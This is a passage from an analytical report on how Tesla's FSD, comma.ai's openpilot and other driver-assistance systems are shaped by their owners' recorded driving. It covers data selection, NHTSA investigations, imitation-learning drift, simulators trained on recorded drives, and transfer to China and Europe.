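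Musk and Elluswamy's statements make this the best-supported link between owners' habits and FSD's behaviour. It is *documented* that drivers rarely stop fully at stop signs and that Tesla trained the system specially to obey them. It is *inferred* that the habit caused the incomplete stop in the demonstration, since the network could instead have misjudged where the line was.

Drivers' habits are a much poorer explanation when a car doesn't slow down for a stop sign. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Model 3 failed to stop and hit a car turning left. The other car's 82-year-old driver died, and all four people in the Tesla went to hospital. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged", but the public record doesn't establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot.

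That matters because Autopilot's basic functions don't include stopping for signs. The injuries also suggest an impact much faster than a 4 mph rolling stop. This crash doesn't show a link to owners' habits.

### Choosing careful drivers

If most drivers set a bad example, a maker can try to learn from better ones. Tesla first selected drivers for a different purpose, to decide who could test FSD Beta. From September 2021, owners who had paid for FSD and wanted early access had to let Tesla score their driving. Those with a perfect score of 100 got the software first. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps, and in November 2022 it opened the test to everyone in North America who had bought FSD.

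The Safety Score measured forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, close following and how often Autopilot shut itself off because the driver ignored its warnings. Under the original formula, an otherwise perfect score fell from 100 to 98 if 1% of the driver's braking was hard.

Stop signs were not part of the score, so an owner could roll through every one and still get 100. The penalty for hard braking could even encourage bad driving, since it gave owners who wanted a perfect score a reason to continue through a yellow light instead of braking.

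Tesla had a good reason to begin with cautious owners, because they had to supervise unfinished software. But its safety score attracted enthusiasts as well as cautious owners, which made their disengagements an unusual sample. Cautious owners may take over early, while enthusiasts may wait to see what happens. The score did not necessarily determine whose manual driving Tesla used to train version 12, and no evidence connects it to a particular failure.

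Tesla also filters clips by the quality of the driving. During the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that data quality was very important and that large amounts of mediocre data did not improve the system. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published the same year, describes people grading clips and looking for what a five-star Uber driver would do. That standard is reasonable for smooth driving, but it may not exclude clips of drivers rolling through stop signs, since few passengers would lower a driver's rating for doing so slowly at an empty junction and some might prefer it.

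Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has gone further in selecting drivers. It says it scored its owners' driving and trained its end-to-end system, which turns sensor data directly into a driving path, on recordings from the small minority with the highest scores. This should help with skills that vary a lot between drivers, such as keeping a steady distance or merging without forcing others to brake.

Selecting good drivers helps less with habits they share. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker keeps the best 3% of drivers, and that they stop fully at 5% of stop signs, ten times the rate Elluswamy gave. Rolling stops would still make up 95% of the clips, and the average lowest speed would fall only from 3.98 to 3.8 mph. To make full stops the majority, the maker has to select clips by what happened at the junction, regardless of who was driving.

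Choosing a few drivers also discards most of the rare events. In the earlier example of a lorry shedding its load in fog, the best 3% of drivers would supply about 11 of the fleet's 375 clips a year if they drove as much as everyone else. They would probably supply fewer if skilled drivers avoid driving in fog. Skilled drivers also get into trouble less often, so their recordings contain fewer examples of getting out of it.

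A maker can reduce this drawback by using everyone's clips to teach the model what objects look like and only the best drivers' clips to teach it how to drive. A link between Li Auto's selection and any failure is also *not shown*.

### Priority for Musk and "VIP" drivers

Some former and current Tesla workers have said that the company selected driving data for reasons that had little to do with drivers' skill. According to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*, Business Insider spoke to more than a dozen of these workers in 2024, all but one of whom remained anonymous. They said that clips from Musk's cars received especially close scrutiny. Several labellers said they had worked specifically on routes around the offices of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter and a mansion Musk used to own.

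Three workers with direct knowledge also told Business Insider that Tesla sometimes put recordings from "VIP" users into separate queues. The VIPs were drivers likely to share their experiences online, such as YouTubers. One former employee said the work on Musk's car "felt dishonest." Electrek's account of the reporting includes no response from Tesla.

The practice has a reasonable justification. People who make videos about FSD push it to its limits, so their recordings may contain more failures per hour than recordings of ordinary commutes. Some of the workers made this argument. Musk also gives engineers detailed feedback.

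The effect on other owners depends on how much labelling Tesla diverted, which the reporting doesn't quantify. If, for example, 100 favoured drivers received 10% of the labelling effort and 400,000 other owners shared the rest, each favoured driver would get more than 400 times as much labelling as each other owner, but the others would lose only a tenth of what they would have had. The favoured drivers' routes could therefore improve a great deal with little effect on everyone else's.

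The greater harm would then be that the public misjudges the software. Musk has encouraged people to judge FSD by videos posted online, and those videos would show it on the roads where Tesla had worked hardest. Electrek's writer had used FSD Beta for more than two years and found it worse in Quebec and the north-eastern United States than in videos from California. This fits the workers' account, but snow, road design and people choosing to post their successful drives could also explain it. The link between the priority queues and weaker performance elsewhere is inferred from second-hand evidence.

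In *Tesla Autopilot developers told to ignore road signs, mind their own business*, Mulach recounts another Business Insider interview, in which an anonymous labeller said that managers had sometimes told staff to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs. If a label set leaves out these signs, a network may struggle to learn why some drivers wait at a red light and others turn.

But this is one person's account, and the instruction could have been innocent, for example if another team labelled the signs. The interview doesn't link the instruction to any specific crash or traffic violation.

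### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations with FSD engaged. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

| Behaviour | Crash reports from Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, or failing to stop fully or stay stopped | 6 | 18 | 1 |
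| Entering an opposing lane or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one of these behaviours. The red-light row also includes complaints that the car showed the wrong signal colour on its screen. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. Four of the six crashes injured someone.

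Owners' habits are a weaker explanation for FSD running red lights than for its rolling stops. Most drivers wait at a red light, so a network that copied the majority would wait too, though one that copied people in every respect would sometimes run the light, as people do. To find out whether FSD runs red lights more often than people do, researchers would need to know how many signals it encounters as well as how many it ignores.

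Learning from drivers could still have contributed in another way. Recordings from the United States contain many cars that stop at a red light and then legally turn right. They also show drivers setting off at the same moment as the car in the next lane. A network could learn to set off when the neighbouring car does, instead of when the light turns green, and then follow a car whose own lane had a green arrow.

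Tesla could test this in its simulator by keeping the light red while the neighbouring cars drive away, but nobody has published such a test. The wrong colours on the screen suggest a failure to read the signal at least as strongly as they suggest a habit learned from owners. A link between owners' driving and the red-light failures is *not shown*.

FSD Beta was already going straight from turn-only lanes in 2023, when hand-written code made more of the decisions. If that fault persisted after the switch to imitation, the cause may be something the versions share, such as difficulty reading arrows on the road.

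Speeding would be a better test of whether FSD copies bad habits, since drivers often exceed the limit. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The file, DP26010, covers about 1,000 cars and lists no crashes.

The alleged behavior is consistent with the cars imitating ordinary drivers, but the agency has not confirmed the allegation, and no link to drivers' habits has been shown yet. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, so the cars could also be misreading the signs or using the wrong map data.

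### The junction in Joppa

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transportation authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. By the time the investigation opened, the agency understood that Tesla had acted to address the problem there.

The cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence. If 25 red-light reports were spread at random across 300,000 equally busy junctions with traffic lights, the chance of any two sharing a junction would be about one in 1,000. Real junctions vary in how busy they are, and local police may have drawn attention to this one, but something about its layout, its signals or Tesla's map of it probably caused the errors.

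What we can learn about generalisation from Tesla's action depends on what the company did. It might have corrected its map, for instance by recording which signal applies to which lane. That would help Teslas passing through Joppa but not those at similar junctions elsewhere. If one junction in 1,000 had the same confusing feature, there would be about 300 of them, and the correction would fix only one.

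Tesla might instead have added clips from Joppa to the training data. The network could then have learned something general about signals, such as how to tell its own light from one for the next lane. Or it could have learned to recognise Joppa, perhaps from a petrol station or a row of trees, and to wait there. Either way it would behave correctly at the junction, so nobody could tell from successful drives through Joppa which of the two it had learned.

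To find out whether the repair generalised, Tesla would need to test the new software at similar junctions kept out of the training data. Its cars could use an upload trigger to find junctions with the same arrangement of lights, and run the new version in shadow mode while their owners drive. If the software improved as much at those junctions as at Joppa, the repair would have generalised.

The total number of reports is a poor substitute for that test. EVMagz pointed out that the total kept growing after the October count, part of which came from Joppa. By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its questions, the agency had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. But 18 of the 22 reports added since October were complaints, which publicity may have prompted, as it may have with phantom braking.

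NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for the information that would help most. Tesla must give the coordinates, software version and map version for each incident, and must state for each crash whether the car's perception conflicted with the map. It must also describe every relevant software change, the reason for it and any evidence that violations fell. Unlike the agency's later letter about poor visibility, this request has no question that mentions training data, so even complete answers might not show what the network learned from.

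Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, but NHTSA extended the deadline for parts of the answer three times. In January, the company said that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In February, NHTSA gave it until 9 March to supply video and vehicle data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then moved the deadline for the questions on tests and software changes to 13 April.

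NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings by early April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall, an upgrade of the investigation to an engineering analysis or a decision to close the case. It also had not disclosed what Tesla changed at Joppa.

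## Openpilot: training a driving model on recordings from its users

Skilled drivers' recordings contain few recoveries. This matters even on an ordinary road, where a car that has drifted towards the edge of its lane needs to steer back. The American company comma.ai has written publicly about this problem. It makes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners fit to cars they already have, and trains the driving model on recordings those cars upload.

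### The fleet and its uploads

Owners mount a $999 device containing cameras and a computer on the windscreen and plug it into the car's control network. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), openpilot controls both steering and speed in some car models. In others it only steers, and the factory cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. Like Autopilot and FSD, it is a Level 2 system.

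Comma.ai reports more than 30,000 cars with its devices and about 415 million miles driven. By Tesla's own figures, its fleet covers that distance in about two days. But comma.ai's fleet has a wider range of cars, with more than 350 models from 27 brands. The company's list of *Supported Cars* refers to the American market unless it states otherwise. Many models on the list need a factory option such as adaptive cruise control, so people with older or more basic cars mostly can't contribute data.

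The device uploads driving data by default, according to the *openpilot Documentation*. The project's introductory page, *openpilot*, includes the road-facing cameras, GPS, motion sensors and messages from the car's internal network in its list of what the device logs. The device logs the driver-facing camera and microphone only if the owner opts in. Owners can turn data collection off, whereas Tesla owners have to turn on the sharing of training clips, so Comma.ai probably loses data from fewer owners at this stage.

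Since March 2025, owners have also been able to turn on "Firehose Mode", in which a device with a good power source and an unmetered connection, usually Wi-Fi, uploads as much as it can. This favours data from people who park within range of their home network.

### Why a good copy drifts

In an early attempt, comma.ai trained a network to copy the human driver's steering angle for each recorded image. George Hotz, the company's founder, recalled in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023) that it would drive for maybe ten seconds before its errors accumulated and the car drifted to one side. It had some tendency to avoid crossing the lane line, but it was unusable.

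An example with invented figures shows how such a model can still do well in tests. A car in the middle of its lane has 90 cm to spare on each side. Model A's slight steering error moves the car 5 cm to the right every second, and the model has never learned to steer back. Model B is a little less accurate. Every second, it moves the car 6 cm to the right but also removes a fifth of the accumulated offset.

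| Time | Model A, distance from centre | Model B, distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 5 seconds | 25 cm | 20 cm |
| 10 seconds | 50 cm | 27 cm |
| 18 seconds | 90 cm, at the line | 29 cm |

A test on recordings would reverse this ranking and put Model A first, because it is off by 5 cm and Model B by 6 cm. Each test image comes from a drive in which a person kept the car near the middle of the lane, so both models always start from there. Model A's mistakes never add up in the test because the next image shows where the human driver was, not where the model would have taken the car.

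This is a covariate shift that the model causes by its own driving. Importance weights can't correct it, because there are no recordings of a car 50 cm off centre to reweight.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings. If every mistake were harmless to what followed, it would make about εT mistakes in T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is also wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps, and the expected total is at most

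ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With ε at one in a thousand, 100 steps give at most about 5 wrong steps and 200 steps give at most about 20, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if the mistakes stayed separate. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

This is only a bound, though, and a model that can recover from its errors will do much better. Hotz's network evidently had some ability to correct itself, but not enough.

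Comma.ai first added a hand-written correction. A second network estimated the positions of the lane lines, and the software adjusted the steering angle by subtracting a multiple of the car's offset. The first version of openpilot worked roughly this way. But lane lines have no clear definition, so the company could not train the second network on a simple sensor reading, as it could for steering. Comma.ai stopped relying on lane lines in 2021.

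### Collecting corrections where the model goes wrong

A more general remedy is to let the model drive and ask an expert what it should have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this method, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes its steps. In round t, a mixture of the expert π* and the current model π̂ controls the vehicle:

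π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

Here β_t is the expert's share of control. The expert then gives the correct action for each situation that came up. The method adds these labeled situations to the data from all earlier rounds and trains the next model on the whole collection. In the example above, Model A would drift to 50 cm, the expert would label that position "steer left", and the next version would train on an example that ordinary drives did not supply. If a single mistake is easy to recover from, the expected number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods.

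In a racing game, a car can leave the track many times without harm, but on a public road someone would have to let the car drift and then label the drift. An owner who grabs the wheel provides something similar. But drivers differ in how much drift they tolerate, and most will step in well before the car reaches the positions that the training data covers least.

### A simulator made from recorded drives

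Comma.ai addressed this problem by letting the model make its mistakes in simulation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that the company built from its users' recordings instead of by hand.

The older one is "reprojective". It estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image, then redraws the scene as if the camera had been somewhere else, such as half a metre to the left. This works only for small displacements, typically under 4 metres. It also treats the scene as frozen, so if the simulated car swerves towards another car, that car doesn't react. Lighting at night also comes out wrong.

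The redrawing leaves visible flaws that grow with the displacement, and the driving model can learn to use them as a cue. A certain kind of smear means that the simulator has shifted the car, so the model can steer back without having learned anything about lanes. Goff and colleagues call this cheating, and they limited it by adding noise to the vision network's output so that only about 700 bits of information per image could pass through.

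The newer simulator is a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from the previous images and the car's movement. The version used in most of the experiments had 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. Its errors can also compound, because it predicts each new image from images it has already generated. To make it less sensitive to these errors, the researchers corrupted the earlier images in some of its training samples.

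Training in either simulator requires labels for the right action, which an expert provides in DAgger. Here, a planning network provides them. It receives the last two seconds of the simulated drive and one second of the real drive from a few seconds later. If the simulated car has drifted to the right, the planner plots a path to where the human driver ended up. Goff and colleagues call the resulting pull "recovery pressure". The driving model receives only past data and learns to predict the planner's steering.

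Many copies of the simulation run at once with the latest driving model in control, and the results are used to update it. The simulation also varies how the car responds, for example by delaying the steering or adding wind, so that the model doesn't depend on one car's behaviour.

Using the real ending as an anchor has a drawback. In the examples that Goff and colleagues show, the simulated scene changes to fit the ending, in one case by turning a traffic light green. A simulator that makes every drive end as the recorded one did can teach a car to return to the middle of its lane, but it is poorly suited to teaching the car that some mistakes end in a crash.

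Across 1,500 simulated drives, the world model's images also showed less drift on average than the half-metre sideways movement the researchers had commanded.

### Results in simulation and on the road

Goff and colleagues compared three driving models, one trained by plain imitation of the recordings and two trained in the simulators. All three had the same two-part design, and their training differed only for the second part, which turns camera images into steering. The first two tests used MetaDrive, a conventional hand-built simulator, and started the car slightly out of position. The last test measured how far each model's predicted path was from the human driver's in 1,500 recordings not used in training.

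| Test | Plain imitation | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The imitator did best on the recordings test but failed most of the driving tests, much like Model A. MetaDrive's graphics look little like a real road and might have hurt all three models, but the other two coped with them. A link between missing recovery data and drift is therefore *documented* by experiment, at least for this design. The recordings lacked recovery data because the people in them drove well, and recordings from more owners of the same skill would lack it too.

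The company then put the two simulator-trained models in the cars of 500 users for about two months. The models controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control handled the speed.

| | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of time engaged | 27.63% | 29.92% |
| Share of distance engaged | 48.10% | 52.49% |

These results show that people found both models worth using. They are weaker evidence that the world model is better, since a gap of two to four percentage points could come from a change in routes or weather. They also don't measure safety, because an owner may leave a flawed system on.

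In the table, owners using the world model had openpilot on for 30% of the time but 52% of the distance, so their average speed was about 2.6 times as high with it on as with it off. Most of that use must be on fast roads, as with Autopilot. This also affects the next round of data, because when openpilot steers, the recording shows the model's driving instead of a person's. The fleet therefore records less new human motorway driving as owners rely more on openpilot there.

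### Releases since the paper

Later in 2025, comma.ai began using the planner with hindsight to train the public version, with the release of *openpilot 0.10*. Previously, the model predicted where a human would be, and a hand-tuned program worked out how to get there. The training images still came from the reprojective simulator.

The world model took over that part too in *openpilot 0.11*, which kvynlim dates to 17 March 2026 in *comma.ai openpilot*. By then the world model had two billion parameters and had been trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving. Comma.ai described the result as the first robot shipped to real users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

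This release fixed a second fault caused by missing situations. The reprojective simulator could shift the car only slightly forwards or backwards, so it could hardly show a car speeding up or slowing down to a suitable speed. According to comma.ai, this is why its earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on motorways. The company started the new model at various speeds on an empty simulated motorway and found it much more confident in choosing a speed. This link is also *documented* by the maker, though the gap was in the simulator rather than in owners' uploads.

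Comma.ai also reported that users of its nightly test version had come to prefer the mode in which the network controls the speed. These are probably openpilot's least typical users. The company's most recent release, openpilot 0.11.2, came out on 23 October 2026.

### What the simulator can't add

Every simulated drive begins and ends in a recording that an owner uploaded. The simulator can move the car half a metre sideways or make it brake late, turning one good drive into many imperfect ones. It has no recording to start from for a mountain road that no user has driven. A world model can presumably combine things it has seen separately, such as a bend and snowfall, but testing how well it does so would require real recordings of snowy bends.

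The recorded ending also reflects how the owner drove. If owners roll through stop signs, as Tesla found its customers do, the planner will guide the simulated car to do the same.

As comma.ai has collected more data, the amount of driving recorded has so far grown more than the number of drivers. In late 2025, the company replaced its list of training recordings with a much larger one.

| | Old list | New list | Increase |
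|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute recordings | 437,067 | 2,244,680 | 414% |
| Drives | 206,251 | 940,724 | 356% |
| Devices | 11,400 | 15,201 | 33% |
| Types of car | 210 | 228 | 9% |
| Countries | 71 | 77 | 8% |

The average recording time per device rose from 38 minutes to 148. Comma.ai said the new list was more diverse and improved all the models. Both claims are believable. More recordings from one owner can show a new road or a thunderstorm, but they show the same car, usually with the same driver, and probably often on the same commute.

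Comma.ai uses 2.5 million minutes of driving recordings, mostly unselected and without labels, and contrasts this with training on carefully chosen rare cases. Using unselected recordings avoids the distortions that Tesla's upload triggers can cause, but hazards that are rare on the road remain just as rare in the simulator's training data.

Most of what is known about the owners is inferred from what they need to take part: a fairly recent car, $999 to spare and the confidence to let an add-on device steer. 汽车商业评论 describes them as dissatisfied with their car's own driver assistance but unwilling to replace the car. Many run "forks", versions of openpilot that other programmers have modified, and comma.ai has begun to accept recordings from these too. Hundreds of users of one fork, sunnypilot, had contributed by March 2025. The devices are concentrated in the United States, with smaller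 clusters in Europe, the Middle East and East Asia.

New hardware can also cause distribution shift. The comma four's driver-facing camera, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, sits in a different position from the one in earlier devices. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma.ai explained that it therefore needed recordings from the new position, and asked new owners to turn on uploads from that camera. The recordings come only from people willing to share video of themselves driving, who may well behave differently at the wheel from people who refuse.

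Heat also kept a few drives out of the training data. Before April 2026, a comma four that had reached 75°C in a parked car would not start until it cooled, which happened to 125 devices in one 30-day period. Comma.ai then raised the limit to 85°C.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and about 30,000 of comma.ai's devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana running a fork of openpilot called FrogPilot hit an empty police car that was standing in the left lane with its lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota (IT之家, *第三方后装智驾闯大祸*, 2026).

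Comma.ai disclosed that before version 0.10, its filters discarded 78% of low-speed frames when it trained the part of the model that detects the car ahead. Version 0.10 cut that to 52%, which the company said significantly improved the detection of stopped cars, especially when approaching them at low speed.

The link between the filter and the five crashes is only inferred, and the evidence is thin. The discarded frames came from stop-and-go traffic, whereas the police car was stopped in a lane where traffic was moving. Some of the crashes may have involved forks, which can change how the car follows and brakes. On some car models, the factory cruise control does the braking, so comma.ai's data may have played no part. The company also warns that openpilot may perform poorly when a stationary vehicle is in its lane, and it limits how hard the software can brake, so a car could detect the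 obstacle and still hit it. Even if the device was switched on, openpilot may not have been controlling the car.

Outsiders can examine this more closely than they can with Tesla, because comma.ai publishes its software. Anyone with recordings of cars approaching stopped vehicles at different speeds could run the versions from before and after the filter changed, and count how many of the stopped vehicles each version detects, to see whether the improvement extends to motorway speeds. To isolate the filter's effect from the other changes in version 0.10, comma.ai would have to retrain the model with only the filter changed.

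## Tesla and Wayve: driving models in countries they were not trained on

Most of comma.ai's devices are in the United States, and Tesla built Full Self-Driving (FSD) largely on recordings from North American roads. When such a model is used abroad, the road layouts, vehicles, weather and laws all change at once. Some of these changes are covariate shift, which relevant recordings from any country can help with, while others are concept shift, which more recordings from home can't fix.

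### FSD in China

Tesla had about two million cars in China in early 2025, but the country's data laws kept it from training on their recordings, according to Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval*. *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk told investors Beijing would not let Tesla send training video abroad and Washington would not let it train in China. Tesla had finished a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store Chinese recordings, but it trained its models in Texas.

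Notebookcheck quotes Musk saying that Tesla used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets to teach its system Chinese signs and traffic rules, and that it also built Chinese bus lanes into its simulator. Such videos are a poor substitute for fleet data because they usually lack the driver's steering and pedal inputs, which imitation learning needs, and because people probably post striking scenes more often than routine junctions.

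Tesla first released its driving software for Chinese city streets on 25 February 2025 (林, 2026, *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*). In a test drive by the car blogger Chen Zhen, the car committed seven violations, according to Automotive World. It drove in cycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight from turn lanes. Carscoops reports that in Beijing the software repeatedly mistook cycle lanes for turn lanes. Electrek found that early users liked how natural the driving felt but reported the same trouble with local rules, and that the software sometimes mistook red balloons for traffic lights.

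Tesla planned a free trial from 17 March to 16 April 2025 but paused it within days. China's industry ministry had just started requiring approval for updates to driving software, as Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025) explains, so the pause doesn't show that the violations worried regulators.

The gap in the training data is *documented*, because Musk described it. Its link to the violations is *inferred*, and is stronger for some than for others. FSD also goes straight on from turn-only lanes in the United States, where Tesla has plenty of recordings, so a lack of Chinese data is not needed to explain that error. The same applies to a head-on collision in China that a Tesla owner livestreamed. Electrek reports that the car had moved into the oncoming lane, an error NHTSA is also investigating in the United States. The cycle-lane errors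 are easier to attribute to missing local data.

Tesla later found a way to train inside China. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post described a local AI data centre and "localised training capabilities". On 4 December 2026 the company began releasing a new version called Tesla Assisted Driving. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) reports that it handles city junctions and roundabouts under supervision, but that drivers must take over at motorway toll stations. The model may not be ready to handle toll stations itself.

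If the new version commits fewer violations than the February 2025 version, Chinese recordings may be the reason, but the software has also changed in many other ways.

### A roundabout and a cycle lane

Roundabouts are an example of covariate shift. They are rare in the United States and common in much of Europe, but a driver entering a modern one in Indiana or Denmark follows the same rule and gives way to traffic already on it. In an invented example, roundabouts make up 2% of the junctions in an American training set and 40% of the junctions the car meets in Europe. If the software makes one mistake per 1,000 ordinary junctions and ten per 1,000 roundabouts, moving to Europe raises its average from 1.18 to 4.6 mistakes per 1,000 junctions.

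Importance weights can help here by counting each roundabout clip 20 times. The effective sample size would fall to about 12,000, which is still plenty to learn from. The maker could also collect more clips from American towns that have roundabouts, without sending cars to Europe.

A cycle lane on the right of the car can produce concept shift. California law tells a driver who is about to turn right to move into the cycle lane first. In China the driver has to stay out of it. Suppose a training set holds 100,000 clips of such turns, all from California, and every driver in them moves over. If the scene is exactly as common in Beijing, then

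w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x) = 1

for every clip, so reweighting changes nothing. The model moves into the cycle lane before every turn, and in Beijing it is wrong every time.

Adding 5,000 clips from Beijing might not be enough. If the streets look alike, moving over is still the right response in 95% of the clips, and a network that picks the most common response will keep moving over. But if the network also receives the country as an input, 5,000 clips may be plenty, because it has only one rule to learn. The probability of each response given the scene and the country, p(y | x, country), stays the same between training and use. Only the mix of countries changes, so adding the country as an input turns a concept shift into a covariate shift.

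Number plates, signs and road paint often show which country a car is in, so a network trained on data from two countries may learn the difference without a label. A maker can also train a separate version for each region. FSD's behaviour in Beijing looks like something it learned from American roads, though the car may instead have misread the markings.

To handle Chinese bus lanes, a driving model needs a clock as well as camera images, and it has to read the lane's hours on the sign or get them from a map. Musk said that cars can use these lanes only at certain hours and that entering one at the wrong time brings an automatic fine. Two identical images taken a minute apart can therefore require different actions. A map can supply rules that don't appear in a few internet videos. Tesla has had a mapping partnership with the Chinese technology company Baidu since 2020, according to Global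 China EV.

### Europe's approvals and tests

Carmakers in the United States certify their own systems and the regulator checks afterwards, while in the European Union an authority has to approve a system first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). Drivers must keep their eyes on the road but can take their hands off the wheel, as long as their hands are free to take it again. RDW says that European and American cars run different software versions that are not comparable, so American crash figures are weak evidence about the European version.

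According to Tesla's dossier for European regulators, trained operators drove nearly two million miles by hand in Europe to collect labelled training data, including about 202,000 miles in Germany, 183,000 in Britain and 38,000 in Finland. At the pace Tesla claims for its worldwide fleet, customers' cars cover two million miles in about 14 minutes. But because the operators' job was to drive well, their data should contain fewer of the habits found in owners' driving.

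Tesla then tested FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, none of which it had used for training. A safety driver took over if the car was about to do something unsafe or illegal, and the company counted each takeover in a test scenario as a failure.

| Task | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Junction | 73,230 | 99.2% |
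| Roundabout | 6,974 | 98.9% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 94.1% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Staying out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 92.9% |

Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical. The car handled roundabouts well even though they are rare in America, as one would hope for a covariate shift that the maker has collected data on. It did worse with bus lanes and stop signs, where it has to obey a marking or a sign. The failures at motorway exits don't fit this pattern, since leaving a motorway is much the same everywhere.

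The bus-lane failures also cluster. In daytime tests, 58 failures in 291 tests appear to come from a single city, which the results don't name. The other cities had 3 failures in 556 tests. The counts suggest that the car made 97 daytime runs in that one city, with three bus-lane tests on each, so a single confusing lane that it got wrong on 58 of those runs could explain all 58 failures.

That possibility affects the whole table. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests, but its cars drove the six routes a total of 611 times, or about 100 times each, so the tests cover only about 2,300 places. Passing the same crossing a hundred times is much stronger evidence about that crossing than about others.

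FSD also covered about a million miles in Europe with no collision that Tesla attributed to it. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would have, on average, about one major or minor collision over that distance on the same mix of roads. A system only as safe as those drivers would therefore have no collisions about a third of the time. Trained test drivers were also there to step in.

Besides relying on Tesla, RDW did its own testing on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of this testing. By the time of that statement in June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", though the explanation does not define a relevant incident. At that point, Tesla had to report monthly instead of yearly.

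Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval without testing the car themselves. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to the European Transport Safety Council's letter *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Slovenia followed in September without running its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. This avoids duplicated work but relies on the Dutch test results carrying over to Slovenian roads. A vote on admitting the system across the EU is due on 15 December, and France intends to vote in favour, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

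Northern European regulators had doubts about this kind of transfer. Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Must Win 55% States, 65% Population Vote After Safety Concerns* describes emails in which Dutch, Swedish, Finnish, Danish and Norwegian officials asked about icy roads and speeding.

Ice is normally a covariate shift, because an icy bend needs the same care in Finland as in Minnesota. The problem is harder if the camera can't tell black ice from wet asphalt, because the same image then requires a lower speed in a Finnish January than in a Dutch June. In that case the car needs a thermometer as well as more training clips.

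Speeding, like the rolling stop, is a case where local custom differs from the law. Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected limit when the traffic around the car does so. In its sample of European drives above the limit, FSD stayed at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that FSD fits in with local drivers, but the regulators were asking whether it obeys the limit. In November 2026, RDW approved cutting the permitted excess from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). A simple rule added on top of the model can correct a concept shift like this one without retraining.

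Tesla also sells FSD in South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. FSD has to drive on the left in Australia and New Zealand, but the dossier's collision rates for FSD in customers' cars come only from North America, where traffic drives on the right.

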